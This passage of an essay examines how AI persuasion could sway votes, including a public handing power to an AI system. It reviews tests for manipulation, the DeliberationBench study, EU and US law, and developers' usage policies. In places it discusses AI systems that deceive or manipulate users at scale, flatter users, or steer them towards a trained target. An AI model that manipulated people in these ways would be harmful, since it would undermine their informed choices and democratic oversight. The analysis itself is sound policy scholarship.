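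Stopping people from agreeing to hand power to AI systems also takes power from them. If a council of experts could overrule a vote because persuasive AI systems had influenced it, the council could use the same excuse to overrule almost any vote. Carlsmith compares attempts to stop rival values from growing to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He warns that such control could lead to totalitarian rule or stagnation, though he thinks the best futures would probably need some of it. A rule that only stops today's majority from binding later ones is easier to defend, because it preserves choices for people who can't vote yet. But it could still stop a majority from making a permanent transfer of power that it understands and wants.

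Finally, a sceptic can say that all of this is speculative. Field experiments have mostly found little effect on votes or opinions, and severe problems were rare in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. These findings are good reasons to doubt that a public will soon be persuaded to give up its power. But none of these studies asked people to vote on giving more power to an assistant they had relied on for years, and a gradual transfer might require little persuasion at any one step. If officials never objected, the water authority's records would not show whether the system was always right or the officials had stopped checking.

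## Tests and rules for acceptable influence

To restrain harmful persuasion, a country needs a test that people can apply before the harm happens. Dowding's conditions for avoiding manipulation depend on what the speaker sincerely thinks, which nobody else can check. Other tests depend on how listeners respond, and developers and lawmakers have written similar ideas into their rules for AI systems.

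### Explaining the influence to its target

Under the *disclosure test*, an influence is acceptable only if it would still work after the persuader had explained her aim and her method to the person she was trying to influence. The water campaigner tells everyone that she works for the manager, but she would also have to say something like "I talk about the pipes because you're sick of leaks, I avoid the aquifer because it loses us votes, and I make jokes so that you'll like me."

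Martin could hear all this and still vote Yes, because he has read the engineers' reports and cares more about working taps. A voter who had hardly thought about the aquifer might go home and look up the reports. So the campaign passes with some voters and fails with others.

The test wrongly allows most kinds of pressure. A mother could tell her son that she was going to sigh until he cancelled his holiday, and the guilt trip might work just as well. Subtler methods can also work after they are disclosed, as the chatbot's sales pitch did in the shopping experiment. The test also wrongly forbids some kind acts. A nurse who asks a child about his dog while giving him an injection is trying to distract him, and if she explained this, he would look at the needle.

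### Endorsement with full information and enough time

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test for statements by AI systems, whose beliefs and intentions are hard to establish. It depends on what he calls *semi-ideal conditions*. A person is in these conditions if she has seen all the publicly available information that bears on a question or choice, and has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is. She doesn't have to reason well or reach the right answer. Tarsney then gives two definitions:

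- A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the manager's plan will ruin the aquifer, and would say 50 per cent after reading everything and thinking it over. A remark that lowers her estimate to 20 per cent is deceptive, because it leaves her further from 50 than she began. So is one that raises it to 80. One that raises it to 60 isn't deceptive, because it leaves her closer.

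These definitions are broader than the usual ones because neither requires a false statement or an intention to mislead. Tarsney also doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, since people can be manipulated by advertisements and political messages even when they recognize them as such. He doesn't judge influence by whether it leads people to the truth or to good choices, because an AI system could meet that standard while hiding evidence about vaccine side effects to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

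Under this test, talk about pipes is manipulative if it tends to win Yes votes from people who would have endorsed a No vote after studying the reports, even if the talk is true and the speaker names her employer. Tarsney proposes the standard only for AI, so it would apply to a chatbot that gave the campaigner's speeches but not to the campaigner herself. He thinks people can tolerate mild deception from each other because they have roughly equal abilities and have learned what to expect. An AI system could do the same to millions of people at once, and might do it much better.

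The test wrongly forbids some honest mistakes. If an AI system accurately reports a new study whose result was a fluke, and the rest of the published evidence contradicts it, the report is deceptive by this definition. The test also wrongly allows influence that harms only other people. A persuader could show a factory owner that dumping waste in a river would save him money, and he might endorse the decision after a month of study, even though the waste would harm people downstream.

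When a persuader has changed someone's values, it is also unclear whether the endorsement that counts is the one the person would have given before the change or the one they give after it. Martin is glad he voted Yes, but he might have rejected that vote when he still believed in local control. Semi-ideal conditions give him information and time, but these do not restore his old values.

Researchers could apply the test directly by comparing people's opinions before they hear from an AI system, after they hear from it, and after they have studied the question properly. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours for a single model, which makes it impractical for the many customised versions that campaigns might use. He instead suggests training *defensive systems* to attach missing context to AI-generated statements. A message about leaking pipes might arrive with a note about the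 engineers' warnings. He would also require AI-generated content to come with the name of the model, the instructions it received and its full unedited output.

### Agreement with deliberation

Another approach is to compare an influence with a process that most people consider fair. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey the participants again. An influence passes the test if it moves people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does.

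In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) applied this test to language models. They took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each one a topic and one of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade people. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

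About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change for each proposal with the change in the deliberative polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. If there were no real relationship, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 2 per cent of the time for the political questions and 1 per cent for the chatbot questions. People who had talked about travel showed no clear pattern, but this group was only a third as large, so a weak pattern would have been harder to detect.

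Unlike deliberation, the AI conversations didn't bring people closer together. The spread of opinions, measured in standard deviations, fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. That rise wasn't clearly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

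The six models had similar effects on opinion even though participants liked some much more than others. GPT-5 got lower ratings than the rest on most measures, including accuracy and enjoyment. If this mismatch holds more widely, users' ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to how it influences them.

The results give some reassurance about ordinary chatbots, but a chatbot that shifts opinions in the same direction as deliberation on many proposals could still fail seriously on one. For example, it could match deliberation on taxes, voting and wind power but steer people wrongly about an aquifer. The experiment also didn't test a model that a campaign had instructed to win votes.

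### Whether deliberative polls deserve to be the standard

A deliberative poll would have been a good check on the water campaign. A few hundred randomly chosen residents could have questioned the engineers and the manager's staff together, and the campaigner would have had to discuss the aquifer. If support for the plan had fallen among these residents while rising elsewhere, voters would have had a strong reason to ask why.

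But somebody has to write the briefing materials and choose the experts. If the organisers had left out the aquifer, the participants might have moved towards Yes, and the campaign would have matched the standard. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can choose this material from a wholly neutral position. They add that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy. They also note that old polls become unreliable as the facts change, which is why they left out immigration. Participants can charm each other too, although in a deliberative poll a charming person can influence only her own small group.

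The test wrongly forbids persuading people of a good view that deliberation would not yet lead them to. If someone had held a deliberative poll on votes for women in 1850, the participants might have confirmed each other's prejudices, and a campaigner who persuaded people to support votes for women would have failed the test. The test also wrongly allows any method that moves people in the same direction as deliberation would. If deliberation moves people towards nuclear power, then subliminal messages in favour of nuclear power pass.

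Hewitt and colleagues recognise that a model can reach the same result by a different method, and they don't want developers to use the benchmark as a training target. A model trained to reproduce the results of old polls could learn to push users towards those results in whatever way worked best. Deliberative polls are more useful for finding influence that deserves investigation than for deciding whether that influence was wrong.

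### Whether the method works for any conclusion

A method of persuasion that works equally well for good and bad proposals gives its audience no reason to trust the conclusion. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals are good. If a method wins approval for 80 per cent of proposals regardless of merit, voters approve 24 good ones and 56 bad ones, so 30 per cent of the approved proposals are good, the same share as among all proposals. If it wins approval for 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, voters approve 24 good ones and 14 bad ones, so 63 per cent of the approved proposals are good.

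Costello and colleagues came close to measuring how much an AI's persuasion depends on the facts. Telling their AI to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them, so the instruction made its persuasion more sensitive to the facts.

The campaigner's charm would have worked equally well for the No side. Her facts about the pipes, by contrast, would have persuaded few people in a country with sound pipes. But they would have supported any plan to mend the pipes, including one that spared the aquifer. So her campaign was sensitive to whether the country needed repairs but not to whether this plan was safe. Anyone who uses the test has to decide which question matters.

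Taken strictly, the test wrongly forbids clear speech and good listening, because they help people argue for almost anything. It also allows the promoter's pilot scheme in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, because the scheme's results depend on the truth. Anyone who thinks the scheme was unfair will see this as a mistake too, since the promoter designed it to get as many harmful measures approved as she could.

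### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes as non-binding, break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
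2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to the people who made it or to others.

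The guidelines don't cover the human campaigner, because she isn't an AI system. If the manager had used a chatbot that said the same things, the harm would probably qualify, since the guidelines count harm to third parties and give weight to how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The manager wouldn't have to intend any harm.

The chatbot's methods are harder to classify. The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims and allow it to appeal to emotions as well as reason, which fits the chatbot. But lawful persuasion also has to provide the relevant information, and an informed decision requires understanding the risks. The guidelines list *misdirection*, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another, as an example of a subliminal technique. Eight months of talk about pipes might count as misdirection if the company had designed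 the chatbot to keep voters from thinking about the aquifer.

Openness isn't a complete defence. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, covers techniques that people can't control or resist even when they are aware of them. This avoids the disclosure test's mistake about pressure. But under the recital, ordinary lawful practices, for example in advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission thinks authorities should read the ban narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. A chatbot that discussed the aquifer honestly whenever anyone asked would probably be legal.

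In some ways, shoppers have more protection than voters. According to the guidelines, the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers if a seller distorts its presentation, and consumer law doesn't require significant harm. A company selling water filters could therefore break the law by giving a selective account that would be legal in a speech about the aquifer.

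### Political advertising and free speech

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising, whether or not it involves AI. EUbusiness reports that the regulation applies to elections, referendums and legislation. Since October 2025 it has required advertisers to label political advertisements and disclose who paid for them and how much. Advertisers may target people online only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* describes how negotiators also agreed to bar sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum.

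These rules would affect the manager's advertising, but they wouldn't require any advertisement to mention the aquifer. The campaigner already tells people who pays her. The regulation would restrict a campaign that used voters' personal data to find widowers, but not one that sent everybody the same message about leaking pipes.

The regulation has also had effects that lawmakers may not have wanted. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" for its decision to stop carrying such ads, and Google stopped too. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that at least 2,457 such ads still got through Meta's checks around Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. The newspaper 24 Chasa reported before Bulgaria's April 2026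 election that the state hadn't yet named an authority to enforce the regulation.

Losing political advertisements may hurt some parties more than others. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online campaigning, notes in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that Germany's far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group argues that the disappearance of these advertisements probably helped shape a later state election. The spending figures show which parties had used advertisements most, but not that those parties lost votes without them, and field experiments have usually found that political advertising has small effects.

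The European Commission is still developing the system. A pilot version of its public archive of online political advertisements opened in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The archive is meant to show where sponsors get their money, which would help voters judge a campaigner who is less candid than this one.

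American governments have much less room to restrict persuasion. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence many referendums. The majority held that advocacy shouldn't be suppressed just because it might persuade voters. Even the Massachusetts law exempted votes that materially affected a company's own business, so the water manager could have campaigned under it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just by being false. Fraud and defamation remain unlawful, but since the government can't punish every lie, it has little hope of punishing honest persuasion.

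Disclosure rules have fared better in court than limits on political spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed companies to spend freely on political speech but upheld requirements to reveal who paid for it. California forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading voters into thinking it is human.

### Developers' own rules

AI companies can refuse to assist persuasion that governments must allow. Until September 2025, Anthropic banned all use of its models for campaign and lobbying content. It then narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that target voters. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid all political campaigning and lobbying, as well as manipulation and deception. Under these rules, the manager could ask Anthropic's Claude to draft an honest speech for a general audience, but not to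 tailor messages to particular voters. The manager couldn't use ChatGPT for the campaign at all.

The companies also publish rules for how their models should influence users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets the model appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also includes a version of the disclosure test, treating influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This version works only if the model has learned to be uncomfortable about the right things.

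OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. A model that discussed only the pipes in pursuit of its own agenda would break this rule. The Model Spec lets a model write general political arguments on request, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Experiments have found that personalising arguments makes them little more persuasive, so rules against targeting may leave most of an AI system's persuasive power intact.

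Developers disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious risks. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but dropped it in April 2025 and said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess.

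Frameworks like these are meant for severe harm, and the field evidence doesn't suggest that current models can cause it through persuasion alone. Keeping persuasion on the list would still commit a company to measure it in each new model. A company that relies on usage policies instead has to catch customers misusing a model after its release.

### Who would police honest persuasion

The main objection to all such rules is that whoever enforces them gains power over public opinion. A court can check whether a campaigner lied about the water level by comparing her statements with the measurements. But an official can't decide that true statements have moved the public too far without some view of what the public ought to think. If the government favoured the manager, its regulator could leave the campaigner alone and accuse the engineers of exploiting people's fear of thirst.

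The objection also applies to companies. Voters can remove a government that censors its critics, but users have no vote on how an AI company trains its model. A small change in what the model treats as balanced could affect millions of conversations, and users might never notice.

Laws against fraud also give officials power, and few people want to repeal them. This comparison is a good defence of rules that officials can apply without judging a message, such as a duty to reveal who paid for it. It is a weaker defence of a ban on seduction, because people who dislike a cause tend to find its advocates manipulative. Tests that compare influence with reflection or deliberation reduce this problem because citizens supply the standard, but someone still chooses the information those citizens receive. Tarsney would accept compulsory notes from government-run defensive systems only with very strong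 assurance that the systems were politically neutral, for example if developers had trained them on feedback from a random sample of the population.

### Remedies that restrict no speech

A country can leave the campaigner alone and change how it makes the decision. Courts expect someone who is giving away nearly everything she owns to have had independent advice, and the state could provide advice to the public too. Before the referendum, it could pay engineers with no stake in the result to study the plan and speak in every town the campaigner visited. Oregon has tried a cheaper method, in which a panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters studies a ballot measure for several days and writes a one-page statement for the official pamphlet sent to every voter. Either kind of advice helps only people who listen to it or read it, and a very entertaining speaker may hold their attention better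 than a page in a pamphlet.

The official pamphlet should be required to describe the most serious risk and say how likely the experts think it is, rather than to give each side equal space. Presenting one study from each side, as the journalist in Weatherall and colleagues' work did, can make strong evidence look evenly split. Courts can enforce accuracy in official information without censoring campaigns. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court annulled a referendum on taxing married couples because the government had told voters that about 80,000 two-earner couples were at a disadvantage, when the true figure was about 454,000.

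A waiting period before a second vote can help because persuasion often fades. Suppose No led by 52 to 48 before the campaign, and persuasion moved 6 points from No to Yes, so that Yes won the first vote by 54 to 46. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, about 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If the campaign's effect faded as much before the second vote, Yes would fall to about 49 per cent and lose. But those participants had a single conversation, and a campaigner could keep talking to voters until the second vote. A change like Martin's might also last for years. A waiting period works best against a late burst of enthusiasm, and it gives the other side time to raise money and find a better speaker.

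A *supermajority* rule, which requires more than half of the votes, forces a persuader to change more minds. To reach 60 per cent in the country split 52 to 48, a persuader must win over 12 of every 52 opponents, or nearly one in four, compared with one in 26 for a tie. The 54 per cent who voted Yes would not have met that threshold. But 41 per cent of voters could then block a safe plan. If the rule applied to every change, it would also have protected the manager once it controlled the water. The rule is easier to defend if giving up control permanently requires 60 per cent but a bare majority can take control back.

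Making the decision reversible would have helped most in the water case. A ten-year lease would have let voters judge the manager by what it did, and the girl born in the year of the referendum would have had a vote on a later renewal. A right to cancel is not enough by itself, because repealing an amendment doesn't refill an aquifer. The contract would also need to require the manager to stop pumping if independent measurements showed the water had fallen below a set level. A manager might charge more under such a contract, and voters could then decide whether a permanent one was worth the saving.

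These remedies also give power to whoever decides which transfers count as permanent. But a court can decide that from the terms of the proposal, without judging whether the campaign for it was too persuasive. A patient persuader could still campaign first to abolish the safeguards, so the constitution would have to apply the same waiting period and 60 per cent threshold to any vote to remove them.
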